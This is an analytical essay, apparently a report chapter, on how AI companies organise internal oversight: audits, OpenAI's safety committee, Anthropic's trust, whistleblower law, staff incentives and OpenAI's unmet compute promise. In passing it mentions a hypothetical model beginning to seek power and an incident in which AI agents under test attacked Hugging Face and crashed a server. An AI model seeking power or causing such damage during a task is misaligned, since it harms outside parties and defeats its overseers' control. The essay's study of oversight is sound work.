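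It is less clear where responsible AI specialists belong. Schuett is reluctant to give second-line work to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely think of themselves as managing risk, but the study app's company has nobody else to do it. Schuett counts lawyers as second line if they only advise, but as first line if they are responsible for making a product comply. By that reasoning, a specialist who can refuse a feature shares responsibility for the decision, so somebody else should check how she uses that power.

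### What an auditor would check

At the study app's company, an auditor might spend a week finding out whether the launch review works as the board believes. She should take her list of releases from the system that sends software to users, because a launch that skipped the review may also be missing from the register of reviews. She picks 30 of the year's 720 releases at random and asks for proof that somebody checked the version pupils received. If one release in ten skipped its check, her sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. She also tests a few of the conditions herself. If the product manager has told the board that the two-day message is off for minors, she can open three test accounts and wait two days to see whether the message arrives.

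California's new law already requires the company to pay for an independent audit of the chatbot's risks to children. The company could ask the same firm to examine its launch reviews and report to the board, and this need not cost much more.

At a frontier developer, the people who build a model often test it too, and they may play down worrying results because they want to release it. Schuett suggests that auditors examine how the company chooses its tests and challenge its reading of the results. Staff also have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, because pausing a model is so expensive. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework.

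*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance, including who can override a decision. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence about its dangers, but they need scarce experts, delay releases and soon go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance changes slowly, so an audit of it is cheaper and stays valid for longer. These comparisons are the researchers' judgements, but they suggest that a company with no auditors should start by auditing governance.

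Deciding when to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could arrive three releases late. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Insiders can see sensitive information with less risk of a leak, while outsiders are less likely to worry about their careers at the company.

### Objections to the model

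Critics of the three lines model say it gives a false sense of security, because people in each line may assume that another line has dealt with the problem. Second-line advisers may also lack access to the product team's work or independence from the team, as central and embedded specialists often do. Extra layers cost money and slow decisions. Schuett adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing.

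Schuett accepts most of these criticisms but thinks they depend largely on how a company sets up the model and whom it hires. He may be right, though this defence makes the model hard to test, since its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation. He found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk. There is a little evidence for internal audit alone, but it is based on managers' impressions. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units that the auditors had not visited.

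The model is still popular. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. AI companies seem to be an exception. In 2022, Schuett found that the big technology companies had internal auditors, but he saw no sign that they used the full model. A year later, he could find no internal audit function at any frontier developer. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators were testing particular AI models, but they saw little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' governance.

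### Evidence from the banking crisis

Banks offer better evidence, because many had chief risk officers before 2007 and the financial crisis then tested them all at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank for every year from 1994 to 2009 on six items:

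- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They statistically combined the six measures into one index of how strong and independent the risk function was. Their main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It was 4.7% across the whole sample.

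Banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk in the next. A score one standard deviation higher went with 5.4% lower tail risk when the researchers compared different banks, and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. These differences are equivalent to an average fall on a bad day of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

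A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer may not have caused the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is long-lasting. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a constant attitude, but not the effect of a new chief executive who cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, though the researchers concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

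Their evidence that banks with strong risk functions held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis is weaker. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. Their 2006 sample covered 372 American banks, with details of reporting lines for 85 of the larger ones. The shares of those 85 banks lost 26% on average from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than the others, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

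This evidence for a direct line to the board is weaker than it seems, because only seven banks had one and six others had a risk officer who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could strongly influence the results for groups this small. Aebi and colleagues also could not isolate the effect of the reporting line from other differences between the banks.

They also found that neither of two common remedies, a risk committee or a risk officer on the executive board, made a significant difference to share returns. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. Independence from management therefore doesn't guarantee caution if directors want the same thing as managers.

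These results are also hard to apply to AI because both studies measured losses to the banks' own shareholders, who have an interest in avoiding them. A chatbot that makes lonely children more dependent may harm people outside the company while raising its profits. The bank studies still give the study app's board a reason to hear directly from its specialists, since this takes only an hour of the directors' time every three months. But the board can't use them to estimate how much harm this would prevent.

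### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Some AI companies have given power to people outside management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over launches. According to Fortune (2024), the chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in September 2024, and the committee, which had previously made recommendations, gained the power to delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It reviewed the criteria and test results for o1, a model OpenAI released that month.

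When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee would belong to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that "we're not just talking about existential concerns" (Fortune, 2025). The committee can also consider chatbots' harm to people's mental health, which frontier developers' frameworks for catastrophic risk would normally leave out.

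Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can observe the company's board meetings and see all safety-related information, according to UNB's account of the California agreement.

Kolter testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said other models were late because the committee had asked for more data, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony in a report otherwise critical of the company. The testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a launch, but we don't know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed them.

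The critics mainly worry that the committee may not learn about problems in time. Its members work part-time, and the critics found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the danger. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. A right to see all safety information helps little in such a case unless someone has time to read incident reports as they come in.

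The critics also complained that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter sat on the company's board too. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second nonprofit director who was not on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI standards for the US government, to its board and to the committee. He will be only an observer on the company's board, so the appointment appears to meet the requirement. It also gives the committee another expert, though he can't replace full-time staff.

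### Anthropic's trust and Google's council

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's five members have no financial interest in the company and can choose and remove a growing share of its directors. The trust does not have power over products. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, call it an innovative answer to the problem of governing AI companies, but they had advised Anthropic on it as outside lawyers. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without its members' consent.

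The trust has used its power to appoint directors, and its appointees became a majority of the board when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined, according to Anthropic. The trust also chooses its own new members, and in January 2026 it added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). The trust receives the company's risk reports, but there is no public record of it removing a director or objecting to a release.

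If the trust opposed a launch, it would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the directors would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. That could take weeks, and the model might already have been released by then. The trust is better suited to handling a lasting disagreement about the company's direction. For example, it could replace directors who repeatedly let the chief executive ignore the company's safety policy.

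Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on 26 March 2019, had no such powers. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. They could not stop a project, and Google did not say they could see internal documents. Thousands of people, many of them Google employees, signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

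Google could certainly have consulted its staff before choosing the council's members, but the council's lack of power probably made the argument over them worse. Since the council had no decisions to make, people could judge it only by whose views Google had chosen to honour. It was also very easy to abolish, because no product depended on its approval.

The study app's company is too small for a trust. It could choose one director with no stake in its sales, let the specialists call her without asking the chief executive first, and give her the auditor's reports before he sees them.

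### Why people stay silent

Directors and auditors still depend on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI's directors learned about the GPT-4 test in India only through a corridor conversation. A formal channel for raising concerns should make directors and auditors less reliant on chance to learn of such events.

Employees may stay silent because they feel loyal to colleagues or fear retaliation. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model is beginning to seek power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. He proposes that internal auditors receive such reports. The engineer can trust the auditors more than other departments because they don't work for the research lead. They are also inside the company, so the engineer can show them secrets that would be dangerous to publish. The auditors can then take the case to the board. Internal auditors don't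 usually do this job, and the arrangement works only if they have stayed independent of management.

Other employees don't raise concerns because they expect no action. In a survey of employees at frontier developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the question was about government rather than employers. Even so, employees are unlikely to trust a company's own channel if they never hear what became of earlier reports.

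Anonymity protects employees less than it seems to in a small company. If only three people at the study app's company know that the safety filter failed a test, an anonymous report about it has three possible authors. It would be safer to send the report to the outside auditor, who could investigate it as part of a routine check of all recent tests. The channel should also let the auditor ask the anonymous employee questions, since a first message often leaves out the date or version needed to check it.

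Companies have published little about their channels for raising concerns. OpenAI released its policy in 2024, after journalists revealed that its exit agreements discouraged former employees from criticising it. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that none of the other companies it assessed had published a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had described part of its process in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches, and could report the officer's own conduct to a board member.

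That last provision is important because a channel is useless to someone whose complaint is about the person who runs it. These documents describe how reports should be routed, but outsiders can't tell from them how many employees have used the channels or what happened to those employees afterwards.

### What the law requires

Until recently, all of this was voluntary. Three sets of rules now cover the internal organisation of frontier developers, although one is not yet in force:

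| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main demands on internal organisation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use since August 2025 by companies that sign it | Assign responsibility for the most serious risks, and report to the board on how well the company manages them |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, protect certain whistleblowers and, at the largest developers, provide an anonymous channel |
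| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework similar to California's |

The EU code comes closest to requiring the three lines model. Its eighth commitment separates responsibility for owning a risk, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, providing assurance, and overseeing the whole process. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies can still choose who provides the assurance, so a developer can comply without setting up an internal audit team. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these developers' models since August 2026.

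California's SB 53 took effect at the start of the year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections including transparency requirements*. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. An engineer who notices an incident therefore needs a quick way to reach someone who can report it. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide for lawyers, advises developers to have trained staff monitor their reporting channels. The law also requires the largest developers to give an employee who reports a concern anonymously monthly updates on the investigation, and to share reports with directors every quarter, which addresses fears that reports will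 be ignored or never reach the board.

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk only from employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, although all staff can probably use the anonymous channel to report a breach of the law. A designer who reports an alarming test result may therefore have less protection than a safety engineer who reports the same result. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

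New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law and defined the largest developers by revenue instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The state's Department of Financial Services will make detailed rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That department also supervises banks, so it may know more about risk officers and auditors than most regulators do.

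None of these rules apply to the study app's company, which buys its model, although the state laws on children's chatbots do.

When the law requires a company to create an oversight structure, the company may set it up without letting it affect decisions, which is known as decoupling. After the financial crisis, American law required larger banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the possibility that banks complied but treated the requirement as "nothing more than a nuisance". An AI company could likewise open an anonymous reporting channel and then ignore the reports.

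Penalties may also encourage companies to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The new framework largely covers models released to outsiders, for example, and does not give the Safety Advisory Group the job of judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI can keep the older promises voluntarily, but under SB 53 it risks a penalty only for breaking the newer, narrower ones. The company's auditors and directors should therefore check its conduct against both documents.

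## Securing staff, time and incentives

Auditors and directors can check whether a company keeps its promises, but specialists still need time to do the work. If the study app's specialists have two days for a test that needs two weeks, the chatbot will be released poorly tested, even though an auditor will find a signed review. How much time they get depends on the company's budget and on what it rewards other staff for doing.

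### A low priority

More than 120 of the 161 studies in the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. More specific complaints each appear in fewer studies.

Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 complained that far fewer people worked on responsible AI than on building models, even after companies created dedicated responsible AI jobs. This shortage is a major cause of burnout, according to many studies.

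Specialists also usually have to work within timetables and budgets set by the product team. In two of the studies, published in 2024 and 2025, participants said that lack of time had limited them to superficial tests for bias. In the study app's goodbye test, for example, labelling 500 replies at two minutes each takes one person about 17 hours. If one specialist is free for two days, she can label every reply once, but nobody will label them a second time, so the team won't find out whether its definitions are too vague.

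Leaders also resist specialists when a fix would cost money or delay a launch. Some of the specialists' colleagues respond by choosing better-resourced projects. A team that loses people this way will do less thorough reviews, which gives the company less reason to fund the team.

Start-ups find all of this harder. In a 2021 study that the review cites, people at small firms understood why they should check their models for bias but had little capacity to do so while their firms struggled to survive. Suppose the study app's company had six engineers and enough cash for 35 weeks. A two-week delay would use up 6% of the time it had left to find more money, whereas a large company could lend the team two engineers with little disruption. Deng and colleagues consider it an open question how start-ups can sustain this work. A start-up can at least avoid building features that need more oversight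 than it can provide. For example, leaving out the two-day message would save an afternoon's work.

### Specialists without a product

Ahlawat and colleagues studied how specialists cope with these limits. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics or had done so in the previous three years. The interviewees came from eight companies with between 300 and 300,000 employees. Five of the companies sold mainly to businesses, and three were in social media. Most interviewees were engineers or product managers on responsible AI teams, and five were contractors or volunteers.

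One interviewee's team had its own engineers, designers and product managers, "but we didn't have a product". Every other team in the company used AI, so its members had to find products to work on.

Engineers and researchers relied heavily on personal relationships to find systems to audit and product teams willing to work with them. One researcher, among the first hired to a new team, used "folk knowledge" to learn which systems needed an audit and which lacked the data for one. They often did this networking on top of their official jobs, and it took time away from testing. Product teams could decline to take part, and those that agreed tended to have a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare.

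One applied scientist's team had joined its last few projects at different stages, with different levels of staffing and access to information. To audit a product properly, the scientist had to write software to scrape data from it, because the product team had not provided a way to test the version that customers used.

To win support, specialists often chose problems in the most popular products, where they could report helping many people. They also looked for easy fixes in minor products and responded quickly to emergencies. These choices are sensible for a team that might lose its funding, but they neglect serious problems that affect few people, are hard to fix and have not reached the news.

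### What became routine and what stayed the same

Some of the work became routine at companies with more established programmes, which had release procedures with several checkpoints and named approvers. These procedures were sometimes optional at first, with specialists "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part, and became compulsory once leaders backed them. Product teams had to submit documents about risks and test results, and some senior leaders read them closely enough to question cherry-picked data.

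Specialists also developed standard ways to rank systems by risk, so they depended less on crises and tips from friends. They built tests and filters into software that engineers already used. At one company, an engineer comparing two versions of a product could see the effects on fairness and on business side by side. Tools like this spread more easily than procedures, because two teams can agree to add a test without asking an executive, while a compulsory review needs an executive's support.

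But product decisions often stayed the same. An engineer whose team had added the fairness measure said that "getting it included is one thing" but getting people to act on it was another. Even at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist said the instructions for a major launch amounted to "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," with three months to do the work.

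Ahlawat and colleagues found that specialists had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. A product team gives up little by letting a harm be measured, but it may have to drop a feature to fix it. In one dispute, specialists wanted a generative AI product to block certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it considered the ability to handle them an exciting selling point, though it accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

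Product teams also planned two weeks to three months at a time, so they repeatedly put off work that took longer. They preferred quick patches to fixing the underlying model or data. One company rushed out a blocklist before some public demonstrations, and the blocklist broke other systems.

Specialists struggled to compete with a product team's forecasts because the harms they warned about were uncertain. One said that their reasons were "not the same as saying this can contribute 20%" to the main target by the end of the quarter. Even after a product changed, they could rarely show what harm they had prevented.

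An unchanged decision is not always a failure. Many interviewees thought their job was to supply good information and leave the choice to the product team. One was frustrated by the compromises but still thought product managers should decide, because the product also had to be useful and affordable. But many interviewees knew little about how product teams made decisions, so they couldn't tell whether the teams had weighed their evidence fairly.

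The interviews include only the specialists' side, and product managers might have described the same disputes as reasonable compromises. The timing may also have made the specialists' accounts more negative. In 2023 companies were closing or cutting such teams, and several interviewees lost their jobs shortly before or after taking part.

### Minimum viable ethics

Software companies often release a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers will accept. Ahlawat and colleagues use "minimum viable ethics" to describe the narrow range of ethics work that remains when specialists have to justify it in terms of regulation or product quality.

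Regulation was the most effective argument. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, executives could not override it, however much they disliked it. Specialists also presented ethical problems as product faults. One said that racial bias in how a platform paid its creators would damage customers' trust and therefore the platform's growth. Some did this to avoid a moral argument, while others believed that an ethical product was a better one.

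A public crisis also gave specialists more power, though usually not for long. But one engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content during periods such as elections led to a broader project that continued afterwards.

These arguments leave gaps. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk soon and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". The study app might treat three problems very differently:

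| Problem | Argument from regulation | Argument from product quality | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot makes mistakes in maths | Weak | Strong, because pupils will stop using it | The team fixes it |
| The chatbot poses as a teenager's friend | Strong, because of New York's new law | Weak, because it may increase return visits | The team removes it for minors |
| Lonely adult learners become dependent on the chatbot | Weaker, because the new laws concentrate on children | Weak, because these adults use it more | Nobody pays for the work |

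Work that serves small groups also loses out. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not improve its main metrics. Legal compliance can crowd out other work too. One specialist's team had to switch from explaining how systems worked to meeting legal requirements, and felt it was now serving the company instead of its users.

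Some fixes protect the company and harm the public. A model that refuses to discuss certain identities will produce fewer embarrassing answers about them, but it also leaves the people who hold those identities out of its answers.

The minimum can rise when the law changes. In 2023, an objection to a chatbot posing as a child's friend would have been mainly moral, but the study app's lawyer can now object on legal grounds. For harms the law does not yet cover, a company could let its specialists spend one day in five on problems they choose, without requiring a business case. With four specialists, that is four days' work a week, enough to find out how many adult learners have become dependent on the chatbot.

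### Four arguments for more resources

Deng and colleagues found four main arguments that practitioners use, or think would work, to win more support from their teams and leaders:

| Argument | How a specialist might put it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | "The goodbye test runs overnight in software you already use" | Problems that are cheap to find but expensive to fix |
| Long-term profit and reputation | "Parents will cancel if they read about this" | Harms that are unlikely to become public |
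| Customer demand | "Two school districts have asked how the chatbot ends conversations" | Harms that customers can't see or don't mind |
| Regulation | "New York could shut the chatbot down" | Harms that no law covers |

The case for reducing effort comes mostly from practitioners who want tools that fit how they already build and test models. Academic researchers often evaluate their tools without a real company's deadlines and software. Better tools would help most where teams are willing but short of time, and would not have changed the mind of the product team that wanted to keep its exciting feature.

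Many practitioners said long-term profit was one of their main arguments with leaders, citing customers' trust, the company's reputation and the cost of future lawsuits. But practitioners in many studies also said these arguments tended to produce superficial compliance. The review cites companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for publicity, and others that followed ethical practices only when it suited the business.

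An argument from profit can also justify leaving a harm alone. Suppose a fix would cost the study app $50,000, and the specialist estimates a 2% chance of a scandal that would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000, so by her own argument the company should not pay for the fix. If she has relied on this argument all year, she will find it hard to explain why the company should pay anyway.

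Customer demand differs from long-term profit because a current sale may depend on it. The review gives two examples, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explaining AI systems gained support after customers asked for more transparency. Two examples are limited evidence, but appealing to customer demand should suit a company that sells to schools, because schools can put questions in a contract. It works less well when the customer and the person at risk want different things, as in the street-light project, where the client preferred to send repairs elsewhere.

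Regulation has the best evidence behind it, since both the review and the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues found it effective. Even laws that have not yet taken effect can persuade leaders to spend money. Regulation works particularly well in companies that already have legal and compliance departments, so it may help start-ups less.

The evidence for all four arguments is mainly practitioners' recollections of what persuaded people, and practitioners may not know what else influenced an executive. A specialist should probably begin with the law where it applies, then cite customers' requests, and say openly when the main reason is that the product harms people.

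### When targets reward ignoring a problem

A leader may accept these arguments and still leave everyone's targets unchanged. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that practitioners from a range of jobs and industries agreed that their employers favoured speed and measurable success. It interprets this partly through "bounded ethical rationality", the idea that deadlines and targets narrow people's moral reasoning. If so, time to reflect would help. But people may also see a problem clearly and know that nobody will reward them for fixing it, in which case different targets would help.

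Targets probably matter most for people with no special interest in responsible AI. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) calls them "non-champions" and points out that researchers have mostly studied how to support champions. It is unclear whether the same methods work for everyone else.

Suppose the study app's company has released its chatbot with software that detects goodbyes. The first check shows that the chatbot still presses a child to stay in 300 of its 5,000 long conversations a day, or 6%, when the limit is 1%. Better software would reduce the number to 40, or 0.8%, but building it would take the engineers two weeks and delay the next feature, a group study room, by as long. The product manager also expects return visits to rise by 8% this quarter with the better software, instead of 10%, because fewer children would stay and come back out of guilt.

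His bonus has three parts:

| Target | Bonus if he ignores the problem | Bonus if he fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits rise by 10% | $10,000 | $0 |
| The study room opens by 31 March | $6,000 | $0 |
| The team stays within budget | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $4,000 |

Fixing the problem would cost him $16,000. Even a decent person could decide to leave the software until the next quarter, when he will have similar targets and the same reason to wait.

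If the company paid him another $2,000 for completing a responsible AI checklist, he would complete it, ignore the problem and collect $22,000. Rewarding him for having few known problems would be worse, because it would give him a reason to stop the specialists from looking for them.

A better scheme changes the targets that caused the problem. The company lowers the target for return visits to 7% and pays that part only if the chatbot meets the 1% limit. It also extends the deadline for the study room by any time the team spends fixing a harm that a specialist has recorded.

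| Target | Bonus if he ignores the problem | Bonus if he fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits rise by 7%, and the chatbot meets the limit | $0 | $10,000 |
| The study room opens by the extended deadline | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| The team stays within budget | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Now he gains $10,000 by fixing the problem, and the largest bonus the company could pay is still $20,000. But the company loses two weeks and some return visits. If its leaders won't accept that loss, they will find other ways to press him, and the new targets will make little difference. So the vice-president's bonus needs the same condition.

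The manager could still cheat by having the chatbot start a new conversation after every five messages, which would leave the company with no long conversations to measure. A specialist whose pay does not depend on the result should therefore control the definition and run the test.

*SCOR* (2025), a proposed framework for responsible AI, recommends including ethical performance in executives' targets, with consequences for neglecting fairness findings or users' complaints. It also warns that a company could report adopting 90% of the recommendations from its sessions with users while sidelining their most serious concerns. For example, the study app's company could accept nine small wording changes but reject the tenth recommendation, to remove the two-day message. The company should therefore ask the people who made the recommendations whether it has dealt with the important ones.

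Promotion rules can undo a good bonus scheme. Suppose the engineer who wrote the better software applies for promotion, and has to list the features she has launched and how much they increased use of the app. Her two weeks of work reduced use, so she leaves that work out and will probably avoid such jobs in future. The company could also let her list the harms she found or fixed, and have a specialist confirm them. Specialists need similar protection, because Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that they too may worry about how the company will judge their performance if they work on problems affecting few people.

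There is a little evidence that targets can help. Recent studies cited by Deng and colleagues found that the documentation targets some companies now set have motivated staff to keep up this laborious work. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend giving specialists and product teams shared goals within the system the product teams already use, which some of their interviewees had tried. Neither source reports a test of whether changing bonuses or promotion rules made products safer, so a company considering such a change should compare results across a few teams before applying it to everyone.

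### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Specialists at a frontier developer need computing power as well as time, because testing ideas about large models requires running them. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

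OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to that share, only a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers could request extra computing power between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

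Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned, while another said it had existed from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to secure the team's share. Even a public promise had therefore depended on one person's standing in the company, much like the informal arrangements that Ahlawat and colleagues describe.

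The wording made the promise very hard to check. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose a company had 10,000 chips on the day of such an announcement, and count one chip running for a year as one chip-year:

| Possible meaning | First year | All four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the chips in each of the four years | 2,000 chip-years | 8,000 chip-years |
| 5% of the chips each year | 500 chip-years | 2,000 chip-years |
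| 1% for three years and the rest in the fourth | 100 chip-years | 2,000 chip-years |

A team that had received 100 chip-years after one year would have a twentieth of its share under the first meaning and all of it under the third. The phrase "secured to date" also matters, because if the company owned 100,000 chips by the fourth year, 2,000 of them would be only 2% of its supply.

In July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the percentage was. They left out the commitment's qualifier that this meant computing resources "secured to date". NDTV reported that OpenAI said it continued to uphold the promise over multiple years. OpenAI added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

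The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's answer. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent systems, a much narrower purpose than safety in general, which could include a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving medical advice. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that most of the computing power was to come later. The reports are strong evidence that the team did not get what it had reason to expect, but they can't establish how much OpenAI devoted to safety as a whole.

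A company could avoid this argument by settling five questions when it makes the promise:

| Question | An answer that someone could check |
|---|---|
| How much? | A number of chip-hours, with the calculation |
| When? | A minimum for each quarter, with any shortfall added to the next |
| For what? | A list of projects that count, which the team has agreed |
| Who can refuse a request? | One named executive, who must give written reasons |
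| Who checks? | An auditor who compares the promise with the computers' usage records and reports to the board |

The quarterly minimum is probably the most important, because it would have revealed a shortfall by October 2023, while the team still existed. A company might reasonably want to change the amount if research went badly or chips became scarce. It could allow a change only if the board agreed and the team was told, so that it could not gradually cut what it had promised by refusing one request after another.

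The study app's company can promise staff time in the same way. It could assign the specialists a named engineer for three days a week from January to June, rather than offer them "engineering support". If her manager needed her back for an urgent launch, he would have to replace her within a week or tell the director who receives the auditor's reports.

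## Measuring whether the structure changes anything

An auditor can tell from the engineer's timesheets that she spent three days a week with the specialists, but not whether the chatbot treats children any better. The figures companies usually collect have the same weakness. Suppose the study app's head of responsible AI tells the board that 94% of staff took the ethics course, the specialists completed 72 full reviews, and all ten product teams filed a model card. All of this could be true even if no team had changed a product. The course could be a twenty-minute video that people play while answering email. The specialists may have halved the time spent on each review, and nine teams may have copied the tenth team's card.

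These counts show only that the company has adopted some practices. They are most useful when they are low, because a company that has reviewed nothing can't have improved anything through review. High counts are harder to interpret. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues describes organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare that made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal their commitment, but rarely gave teams systematic support or people with the right expertise. A count of the teams subject to that requirement would have been high even though teams rarely had this help.

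### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in American workplaces. The Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what the law meant and measure their own compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast about her work. Many opened anti-discrimination offices and set up grievance procedures. Employers' responses varied widely, but some spread from one organisation to another because they were effective ways to show effort, according to the podcast.

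Symbolic compliance means creating visible structures that signal obedience to a law, whether or not they achieve its purpose. It can be more harmful than ordinary decoupling because outsiders may come to accept the structure as the standard for compliance. Edelman (2016) argues in *Working Law* that even judges began to defer to employers' structures, so workers who had suffered discrimination had to argue against those structures as well as the employer.

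This can happen even when employers mean well. A personnel manager who wants to prevent discrimination may copy respected employers, and she can see the offices they set up more easily than their results. Companies that copy one another's AI ethics boards and impact assessments are in the same position.

Some of these structures did have effects. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that diversity committees did more than training to increase diversity among managers. They could compare the two because they had data on who the managers were as well as on which programmes companies had.

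### The dispute over privacy officers

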